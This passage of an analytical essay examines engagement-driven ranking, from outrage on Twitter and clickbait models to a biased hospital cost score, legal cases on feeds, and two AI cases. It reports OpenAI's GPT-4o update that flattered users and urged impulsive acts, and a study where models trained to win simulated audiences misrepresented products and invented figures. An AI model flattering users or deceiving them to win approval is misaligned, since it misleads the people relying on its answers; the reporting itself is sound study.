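Some other cause might have affected both the feedback and the later tweets in the Twitter data, so Brady and his colleagues also ran two experiments. In these, a total of 240 people chose between outraged and neutral posts on a simulated site. Those whose outrage got more likes learned to choose it more often. People also followed the habits of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users relied less on likes when deciding whether to express it.

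This fits research on posting in general. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* compared four large online datasets with models first developed to explain how animals learn from rewards. The models predicted people's posting well, and in an experiment, changing how often people received rewards changed how soon they posted again. Because the study concerned the timing of posts, it supports the idea that likes work as rewards but not the claim about outrage.

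People may express more outrage without feeling more of it, or the reverse. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* measured the feeling and found that a person's reported outrage was 0.19 standard deviations higher when they had been using Twitter. Twitter may make people angry, or people may turn to Twitter when something has made them angry.

### The makers of viral videos

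The sociologist Ashley Mears spent time with a network of video-makers, several of them professional magicians, who produced Facebook clips on a large scale. She describes them in *Bringing Bourdieu to a Content Farm* (2023) and in an earlier magazine article. Magicians know how to make an audience wait for the end of a trick, and the group deliberately applied that skill to kitchen experiments, pranks and staged domestic quarrels. The clips opened by promising a surprise, then made viewers wait a long time for it.

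The group could make far more money from Facebook videos than most magicians earn on stage. They judged a video by whether it kept people watching, which is not how performers usually judge each other's work, and Facebook's figures showed them when viewers left. Many viewers commented that a clip was stupid or obviously fake, but the group counted these complaints as engagement too.

Unlike records of likes and posts, Mears's fieldwork shows how creators can come to accept a number as the standard for their work. But it covers one unusually successful group, and people who failed at the same business or refused to try it might describe it differently. Her subjects were also making mostly harmless nonsense, so their example doesn't show that people who chase views will go on to hurt anyone.

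### When does clickbait come with quality?

Even a creator who cares only about engagement may have a reason to make something good. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine when this happens. Each creator chooses how much quality to put into a video and how many tricks, such as a misleading title. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the easier way to do it. But viewers enjoy quality and dislike tricks, and they won't watch a video if they would be better off doing something else. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging video that the viewer would be willing to watch.

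Here is an invented version with two creators, each of whom gains 1 if the platform shows their video:

Viewer's benefit = 1 + quality − tricks

Engagement = quality + tricks

Creator's cost = quality + k × tricks

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the cost of producing one unit of tricks. Viewers will accept up to 1 unit of tricks in a video with no quality. Beyond that, the creator has to match any added tricks with an equal amount of quality to keep the viewer. The highest-quality videos therefore contain the most tricks. Immorlica and her co-authors prove that quality and tricks also tend to rise together in the general model, and they found the same pattern in tweets collected by Milli and colleagues.

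Neither creator can settle on one plan, because the other could then do slightly better and win. Both therefore vary what they make, and on average they spend as much as they gain. The table gives the average results for the video the viewer sees.

| How the platform chooses | Price of tricks (k) | Quality | Tricks | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
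| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking rewards quality here, because creators would lose viewers without it. If viewers put up with any number of tricks, creators would have no reason to provide quality. But viewers gain almost nothing from the quality, because it lets creators add more tricks without driving viewers away. In this example, viewers would be better off if the platform chose videos at random. Creators would then make plain videos without tricks, because neither quality nor tricks would improve their chances of being chosen.

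Quality also falls as tricks take more effort, because creators still need them to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform might therefore raise the average quality of what people watch by revealing more about its formula, which would make the formula easier to game. In the invented example, however, this would not help viewers, whose benefit falls from 0.08 to zero as the effort needed for tricks falls to zero.

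The paper also proves that once creators adapt, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. That doesn't happen with the numbers above, but the possibility gives platforms a selfish reason to consider other formulas. Ranking by quality is difficult because platforms can't observe it directly, as the paper acknowledges.

The model assumes that viewers can recognise a trick and will leave if there are too many. A viewer who believes a staged puppy rescue is real isn't put off by the deception, so the creator doesn't need to make up for it. The model also leaves out the puppy's suffering, which is not part of the viewer's benefit.

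### What a view or a reply earns

The rules platforms use to pay creators also create incentives. X began sharing revenue in 2023 by giving creators part of the income from advertisements among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument made room for more advertisements. In late 2024 X stopped tying payments to those advertisements and began basing them on how much paying subscribers engaged with a creator's posts. This removed one reason to provoke people, but an angry subscriber's engagement could still count.

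YouTube pays creators 55 per cent of the advertising income from their longer videos. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, it pools the advertising money, allots it to creators mainly according to views, and pays them 45 per cent of their allotment. In March 2025 it began counting a public view whenever a Short starts or replays, but it continued to base payments on "engaged views", which leave out people who swipe away at once.

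TikTok's main programme pays for original videos longer than a minute. The programme counts only views that come from the "For You" feed and last at least five seconds. In October 2024, Facebook combined several older schemes into one that pays for videos, photographs and text posts according to how well they perform. All four companies revise their rules often, and the terms described here are from 2024 and 2025.

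None of these programmes pays for provocation as such. A five-second minimum means accidental views earn nothing, and an originality rule discourages copying, but provocative posts can still earn money if they hold an audience. In November 2025 X began to display the country or region where an account is based, and several popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Donald Trump were labelled as based elsewhere. Money is a plausible motive for people abroad to stir up American politics, but the labels could be wrong, and they don't show who was paid or why anyone posted.

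The evidence on mass-produced AI videos is a little more direct. For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and examined the first 500 Shorts that appeared. It classed 104 of them, or 21 per cent, as AI-generated. It also estimated that channels that post only such videos could be earning about $117 million a year from advertising. One new account can't represent all of YouTube, and the earnings figure is a rough outside estimate based on view counts.

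When videos cost little to make, someone who can produce a hundred a day can profit even if most fail. In July 2025, YouTube clarified its payment rules to exclude "inauthentic" content, meaning videos that are mass-produced or repetitive. Creators can still earn money from videos made with AI. Someone therefore has to judge whether a channel has put enough thought into its work, which can't be determined from viewing figures.

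The same payments have also financed much useful work. They allow people who explain mathematics, repair old machines or teach languages to reach an audience that no television channel would have given them, and viewers watch for free. Donaldson, whose cataract video drew fierce criticism, also runs the channel Beast Philanthropy. He says all its advertising and sponsorship income goes to charitable work, which has included a food bank in North Carolina. In 2019 he and the engineer Mark Rober asked their audiences to donate to a tree-planting appeal, which raised more than $20 million in about two months.

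### When the number becomes the aim

Creators who check their engagement numbers every day may come to care about the numbers themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes how people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone may buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps even when rest would do them more good.

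Nguyen had applied the idea to social media in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021). People talk for many reasons, such as to understand something, to comfort a friend or to change someone's mind. Twitter scores all of this talk the same way, by likes, retweets and followers. The scores are clear and arrive quickly, and watching them rise is pleasant, as in a game. But a like can't show whether a reader understood the post or was still thinking about it a week later. Someone who starts posting to explain climate science might gradually start judging posts by their likes, and stop writing careful ones that get few.

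Nguyen mainly worries that such people have handed over part of the work of deciding what matters to them. A number that has to work for millions of users can't fit any one person's life very well. People who keep their own values can adjust them as they learn, but only the company can change what it counts.

One objection is that private standards are not always better than public ones. Creators who ignore their figures may be making videos that please only themselves. A science teacher learns something useful from seeing that most viewers leave after 30 seconds, and creators can use "rich and subtle" values as an excuse for never checking their figures. Numbers can also make performers less dependent on the tastes of editors and critics, who once decided which of them would have an audience.

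Nguyen can accept much of this, because he doesn't object to using a number as evidence. The teacher who shortens a dull introduction is still trying to teach. Value capture would begin if she replaced the lesson with a staged quarrel because it kept more people watching, and considered this an improvement. The change may be too gradual for her to notice, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether her values had changed or she just needed the money.

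Whether cutting pay changes what creators make depends partly on why they make it. Someone who stages animal rescues only for money would probably stop if the videos no longer paid. He never valued the animals, so the rewards did not replace any concern for them. A person who has come to care about the engagement numbers themselves may keep pursuing them without pay, as most of the Twitter users in Brady's study presumably did.

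## Does the same failure appear outside social media?

A measure can also fail its purpose when the people it ranks, unlike social media creators, don't know it exists. In the 2010s, American hospitals used software to find patients who needed extra care by ranking them on the likely cost of their treatment. Two later cases involve language models, the software behind chatbots, which write the rewarded material themselves rather than choosing among other people's posts as a feed does.

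### A health score that predicted bills

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

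The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme. For the rest of the top 45 per cent, the hospital asked each patient's doctor to consider the programme.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. If the score measured need, it should pass this test at every value R:

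Average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of white patients with score R

The score understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic places in the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Under the original score, Black patients' share of these places was already higher than their share of the records, which was about 12 per cent, but far lower than their illnesses warranted.

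The same score passes the test when it is judged by cost instead of illness. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that a Black patient with $5,000 of bills is therefore sicker, on average, than a white patient with the same bills. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and the researchers also cite mistrust and doctors' prejudices as reasons for the lower spending. A patient who went without treatment left no bill for the software to learn from, much as a reader who dislikes a post but scrolls past it leaves little trace in X's score.

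Predicting cost was a defensible choice because sicker people usually cost more and hospitals ran the programmes partly to save money. A professional body for actuaries had also judged ten leading tools by how accurately they predicted cost. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
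|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, but those selected accounted for less of the total spending. Even for a hospital that wanted only to save money, however, total cost was a worse target than avoidable costs. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so the savings have to come from avoidable costs. The algorithm trained on avoidable costs selected patients responsible for 21.5 per cent of them, compared with 18.7 per cent for the algorithm trained on total costs.

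None of the new algorithms came near the simulation's 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had produced the scores, and no hospital could know those in advance.

Doctors' judgement made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and a gap that small could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

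The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that predicted a mixture of cost and health. When tested on past records, this score reduced the racial gap in illness by 84 per cent. In 2019 the researchers said they still hoped to include it in a future version.

Later work has made such errors easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the same problem, comparing possible targets using a small sample. Its developers report that the records of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. But the method works only if somebody has recorded the alternatives to cost.

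American regulators have also acted. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm in the 2019 study left out race but used age and sex, so the rule could cover a similar tool. A tool with none of the listed inputs could predict cost just as unfairly without being covered. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, from an advocacy group that supports the rule, notes that many tools used in health care fall outside its definition. A federal court has since struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations, which IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes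 as concerning gender identity.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

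OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software rates them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. Like a feed's ranking score, the rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and depends on how much weight each one has. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that people use to rate ChatGPT's answers.

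An invented example shows how such a signal can tip the balance. A user asks whether to give up a steady job to sell home-made candles. The older signals give a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. But 60 per cent of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up, and 85 per cent would give one to the flattering answer. If the new signal has a weight of w, the ratings are:

Candid answer: 0.8 + 0.6w

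Flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.85w

The candid answer wins as long as w is below 1.2. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

OpenAI thinks something similar happened. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But the company called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings. User feedback is a likely cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

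A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to viewing time, because it records what a person thought of an answer. When Milli and colleagues built Twitter feeds from people's stated preferences, the feeds became less angry, but giving users' ratings more weight in ChatGPT seems to have done harm. This may be because people can tell right away whether they want more tweets like the one they just read, while the candle-maker may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

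Before releasing a new version, OpenAI also tries it on a small group of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. The group that tried the April update seemed to like it, and it also did well on the standard tests. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

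OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when the user figures look good.

OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure this. Return visits would be a poor measure, because someone who came back every evening to hear that they were right would count as satisfied. A chatbot tuned for continued use could therefore flatter people as much as one tuned for approval. We can't tell from the April episode whether this happens, because OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly and published no figures on whether people used ChatGPT more while it lasted.

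### Competing for sales, votes and likes

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the failure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a more controlled experiment, training language models to win over a simulated audience. They use the title phrase for competitive success that sacrifices honest or safe behaviour.

Each model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a congressional candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each source, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read both while playing 20 characters. Each character commented on the versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most characters chose. In a second method, the model also learned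 to predict the characters' comments, and it won slightly more contests on average.

They did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new sources per task. They used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to check the messages for problems. The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other rows give the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

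| Result | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections: gain | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: gain | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging dangerous or illegal acts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

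Nine of the ten problem rates rose. The exception was the rate for Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained fewer figures from outside the source. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another model's post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78.

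The changes are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, but only from about 9 to 13 in 1,024. Its social media posts with unsupported figures rose more clearly, from about 17 to 49. The summary also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation.

Some of the labels are crude. El and Zou counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, so a true figure from the model's training data would count, but an invented quotation would not. They counted phrases such as "fight for the people" as populist, though a candidate may mean them sincerely. People who checked a sample of 100 labels agreed with 88. The study also had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase could have come from the extra training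 rather than the audience's choices.

The simulated audience is a larger weakness, since its characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. With the second training method, the models' average gains were larger than before in all three tasks. Across both methods, misrepresentation rose again by an average of 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent. But unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. So a model can become more persuasive without becoming worse in every respect, and which problems grow depends partly on the audience.

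El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 real people, who chose the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. The simulation's figure was 55.9 per cent, so the simulated shoppers were a good guide to which pitch people would prefer. But the test did not cover campaign statements or social media posts, and the participants never received a product, whereas a real buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may know enough to penalise invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

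Telling the models to stay faithful to the source did not prevent the failure. El and Zou suggest checking for bad behaviour during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch everything. By Goodhart's law, a model trained to pass the checks might learn to mislead in ways they don't cover. Some companies restrict the training itself. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system blocked it, though it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

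### What makes a feed harder to correct

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering answers because its own model had written them. A platform can stop promoting provocative posts by changing its ranking weights, but the people who learned to write those posts keep their skills and followers, and may work out what the new weights reward.

Training on the popular version made El and Zou's models less truthful, though no one asked them to deceive. Something similar could happen among human creators if the careful ones find no audience and give up, even if none of them plans to mislead. A feed full of exaggeration is therefore weak evidence that its creators set out to deceive.

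The patients in the health study had little influence over their scores. Few knew that the software existed, and they would not become ill deliberately to raise their scores. This made the score easier to fix, because patients would not change their behaviour to suit a new target. Hospitals might change theirs if their income depended on how many illnesses they recorded.

The failures also took very different lengths of time to discover. People could see ChatGPT's flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI acted within three days of completing the release. The health study used scores from 2013 to 2015 and appeared in 2019. No single patient could have noticed the bias, and researchers found it only by comparing thousands of scores with medical records. Feeds are more like the health score, since each user sees only their own. Facebook's researchers were still reporting political parties'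 complaints more than a year after the 2018 ranking change.

Better evidence was available in all three cases outside social media. The hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests. El and Zou could compare every message with its source. OpenAI had testers who sensed something was wrong, though their unease was harder to measure. Platforms can survey viewers, but a staged rescue may fool those viewers. For a charity video, a platform usually has no record of whether the stranger agreed to be filmed or what the giver would have done without a camera.

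## Who is answerable when nobody intended the harm?

Nothing in the study of the hospital software suggests that anyone wanted to keep sick Black patients out of a care programme. The software's makers wanted to predict costs and did so accurately. A social media company can often say that it never asked for the cruelty and ragebait in its feeds. But people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend. Few of us would excuse a driver who killed a cyclist while reading a text message just because he didn't mean to.

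### What a company knew and what it should have known

Suppose a platform gives predicted replies more weight in its ranking, and more insults reach the top of its feeds. On Anscombe's view, staff who wanted the insults intended the harm, while staff who merely expected them foresaw it. If nobody thought about insults, we have to ask whether somebody should have. People are negligent when they take less care than a reasonable person would in their place, so negligence requires neither a bad purpose nor awareness of the danger. Lawyers put recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason, between foresight and negligence.

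In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test of negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution if:

Cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × damage it would do

Suppose testing a new ranking weight in one country first would cost a platform $2 million and prevent a one-in-20 chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance were one in 100, the expected harm would be only $1 million, and skipping the test would be reasonable. Real figures would be hard to find, because nobody knows the dollar cost of a harsher election campaign. The platform pays for the test while other people suffer most of the harm, so a platform that counts only its own losses will take too little care.

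Once a company has measured the harm its ranking algorithm does, it can no longer say it didn't know. Before that, critics can blame it only for failing to investigate or to think ahead. By 2019, Facebook's own data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation and toxicity, but the company's ranking algorithm went on counting each angry reaction as several likes until 2020. That doesn't show that Facebook wanted people to be misled. Early findings can also be wrong, and a company may need time to test a fix that could make something else worse. But after measuring the harm, it needs a reason for leaving the weight unchanged.

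But knowledge inside a large company is scattered. The researcher who writes a memo about abuse rarely sets the algorithm's weights, and the executive who approves them may never read the memo. If we blamed only individuals who knew everything, a company could protect itself by keeping the two apart. It is fairer to ask whether the company had a reliable way to get the memo to someone who could act on it.

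Blaming companies for what they know could also discourage them from finding out. New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of young users relied on internal documents and former employees' testimony, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company shouldn't hire researchers who document harm. Negligence law reduces this incentive, because a company that avoids looking for harm is still at fault if a reasonable company would have looked. Legislators can also require companies to look, as the European Union does.

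### Is optimisation neutral?

One defence of engagement-based ranking is that it takes no side. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The software applies the same formula to every post, whatever the post says.
2. The formula puts first whatever each viewer is most likely to respond to, so the order comes from viewers and not from the company.
3. Someone who only passes on other people's choices isn't answerable for what they choose.
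4. The company therefore isn't answerable when its feed promotes something cruel.

The first step is partly true, but a uniform rule can still favour some people. England once taxed houses by their number of windows, which cost some owners far more than others. In the model by Germano and colleagues, a formula that rewards sharing gives more influence to the people who share most, who on political topics are those with extreme views. Large platforms also consider what posts say. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* notes that Meta and YouTube both have policies for posts that they leave up but recommend less.

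The photograph of the community garden and the jibe at the gardeners show what is wrong with the second step. With X's August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the jibe scores 0.27 and the photograph 0.10. If both weights were 1, the photograph would rank first, with 0.11 to the jibe's 0.09. With a like at 0.5, the posts tie when a reply is worth 0.75, and the jibe ranks first at any higher value. The viewer and the predictions are the same each time, so the viewer's behaviour can't determine the order until someone at the company has decided how much a reply counts.

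Somebody chose usage as the test when a company tries several weights and keeps the one that makes people use the app most, though the company might answer that it lets users decide this too. In the chips model, the content that produces the longest sessions can leave users no better off than if they had stayed away.

The third step is right about some people. A postal worker who delivers a blackmail letter isn't to blame for the blackmail. But suppose the postal service learned that its sorting rules put threatening letters at the top of every pile, and kept those rules because people opened such letters fastest. It would be answerable for the rules, even though it wrote none of the letters.

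The company is answerable for its choice of weights, including its reasons, what it knew about the effects, and whether it could reasonably have found a less harmful setting. That choice alone does not prove the company is to blame for every bad post near the top, and the author is still answerable for the jibe. Even a chronological feed is a choice, and it favours accounts that post often, so if choosing an order were enough for blame, no company could avoid it.

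### Trust between citizens

Some of the harm may not fall on anyone in particular. In *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, Benton (2025) argues that engagement-based ranking could damage the trust that a democracy needs between people who disagree. She bases her argument on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different religions and moral views could live together on fair terms.

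Rawls thought that people learn to be just in three stages. Children first follow the rules of the household because they trust their parents. Later, members of schools, religious groups and other associations keep shared rules because they trust the other members to keep them. Finally, adults extend this trust to fellow citizens, including those whose values they reject. In a passage Benton quotes, Rawls says this trust grows when people see others "with evident intention strive to do their part in just or fair arrangements". So citizens need to see one another's good intentions. If someone knows their political opponents mainly from posts that software selected for the reactions they would get, they have poor evidence of what most of those opponents intend.

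According to Benton, recommendation software gives extra space to hateful, false and extremist posts because they stir people's emotions. She argues that people who see many such posts may come to trust only those who think like them. They would then have less reason to treat everyone else fairly, because they would no longer expect fair treatment in return. She acknowledges that Americans distrusted each other long before social media feeds existed. She also accepts that trans people, for example, have good reasons to distrust people who are hostile to them, but argues that a stable democracy still needs both sides to trust each other to uphold the basic demands of justice.

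The evidence is better for the first part of this argument than for the last. In 2023, Twitter's ranking showed people more hostility than a chronological feed did, and they felt worse about their political opponents just after reading it. But on Facebook in 2020, three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization. Neither experiment measured trust in Rawls's sense, which takes years to build and might take as long to lose.

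### What users and authors are responsible for

The opposite view holds the people who write and respond to posts responsible, because someone who writes an abusive post knows what it says, while the engineer who set the weights has never seen it. Users can also follow other accounts, tap "not interested" or close the app. Companies make similar arguments in court. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that they point to parental controls and screen-time tools, and say that many things besides a platform's design influence how people behave online. Katzenberger and Mak's *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law* reports that Google has argued that parents should make these decisions. Techdirt adds that calling feeds addictive can itself harm people by convincing them that they can't change their habits.

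This is largely right about authors. Someone who injures a cat to film its rescue is far more to blame than any engineer. But a platform is also to blame if it pays him, or if it keeps recommending his videos after it has good evidence of what he does, and this does not reduce his guilt.

It is less convincing about users. One person's click has almost no effect on the ranking, and no user can see what millions of clicks do together. Even steering one's own feed can take more patience than most people have, as Shirali's model showed. The company can see all the clicks and can change the weights in an afternoon. We usually hold people responsible in proportion to what they know and what they can change, and the company knows and can change far more than any user. Children know less than adults and have less control, and most of the recent American cases are about them.

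### Indifference to content in the Supreme Court

On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and the Islamic State group (ISIS) claimed responsibility. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American law that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They argued that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms, did too little to remove it, and recommended its posts to users.

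In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". They matched ISIS posts with likely viewers, just as they did any other post. The Court considered this passive help, but aiding and abetting requires someone to take part in a wrong consciously and culpably.

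The ruling comes close to accepting that optimisation is neutral, but only for one kind of blame. Legally, helping a terrorist means something like joining his project, and indifferent software is good evidence that a company hasn't done so. Indifference is no defence against a charge of carelessness, which is itself a kind of indifference. The link between the platforms and the attack was also unusually remote, since the family didn't allege that ISIS had used them to plan it. And because the case ended before trial, nobody had examined how the ranking worked.

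The Court took up a different question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform exercises editorial judgement when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech, covers that judgement as it covers a newspaper's choice of articles.

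Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, also raised doubts about an algorithm that simply presents whatever it predicts the user will like.

Ranking posts without regard to their content helped the companies in *Taamneh* defend themselves against the claim that they had aided terrorists. After *Moody*, it could hurt them if they seek constitutional protection for their feeds, because they would have to show that the feeds express the companies' opinions about posts.

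### The feed as a mirror

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, known as SB 976, soon tested the point that Kagan had left open. Without a parent's verified consent, platforms may not give an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors. The term covers almost any feed that uses information about the viewer or their device to select or order users' posts. Platforms must also let parents limit a child's time on such a feed, with a default of one hour a day, and choose a feed that isn't personalised.

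NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the law first. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, mostly ruled against it in September 2025 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an opinion by Judge Nelson (2025). According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*, the court thought a feed could fall anywhere between expressing a platform's own message and reflecting users' revealed preferences, and it needed details from the companies themselves to place each feed. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and described how their systems worked.

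On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila used those descriptions against them. He found that each platform first removes posts that break its rules, and he accepted that this is expressive because people wrote the rules to reflect what they think is good or bad. The platform then ranks the remaining posts by combining predictions, such as the probability of a like or a comment. Davila called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He gave the example of a platform that shows a user a series of cat videos because it expects the user to watch them, not because its directors like cats.

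The companies answered that their engineers make expressive choices when they decide to optimise for engagement. Davila replied that this goal doesn't specify what they want to tell anyone. He added that the law doesn't remove any posts, and that minors can still search for whatever they like. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers had cited at the hearing a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video appeared in her feed.

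Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, thinks the order is badly wrong. He argues that a judgement about what will interest a reader is still an opinion, and that publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction have always chosen material that way without asking whether it was morally good. He also denies that moderation and ranking are separate. When a platform decides that a post is bad but not bad enough to delete, it demotes the post, so the ranking includes the moral judgement Davila was looking for. Masnick fears that if recommendations have no protection, a government could dictate what platforms recommend, and perhaps how search results are ranked. Calvert points out that Kagan had said Facebook's and YouTube's content standards show up in their main feeds, which makes it hard to argue that those feeds respond "solely" to behaviour.

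Masnick is right about the ranking. X's code, for instance, applies stricter safety rules to recommended posts than to posts from accounts a user follows. The mirror is also a poor comparison because, as the garden example showed, the same viewer can produce two different orders depending on how much a reply counts. But a company can be responsible for a decision that isn't speech. A car maker decides how stiff to make a brake pedal, and that decision doesn't express an opinion. Masnick could answer that a feed, unlike a pedal, consists of speech, so a rule about its order affects what people read. Davila answered that one expressive ingredient doesn't make the whole feed expressive.

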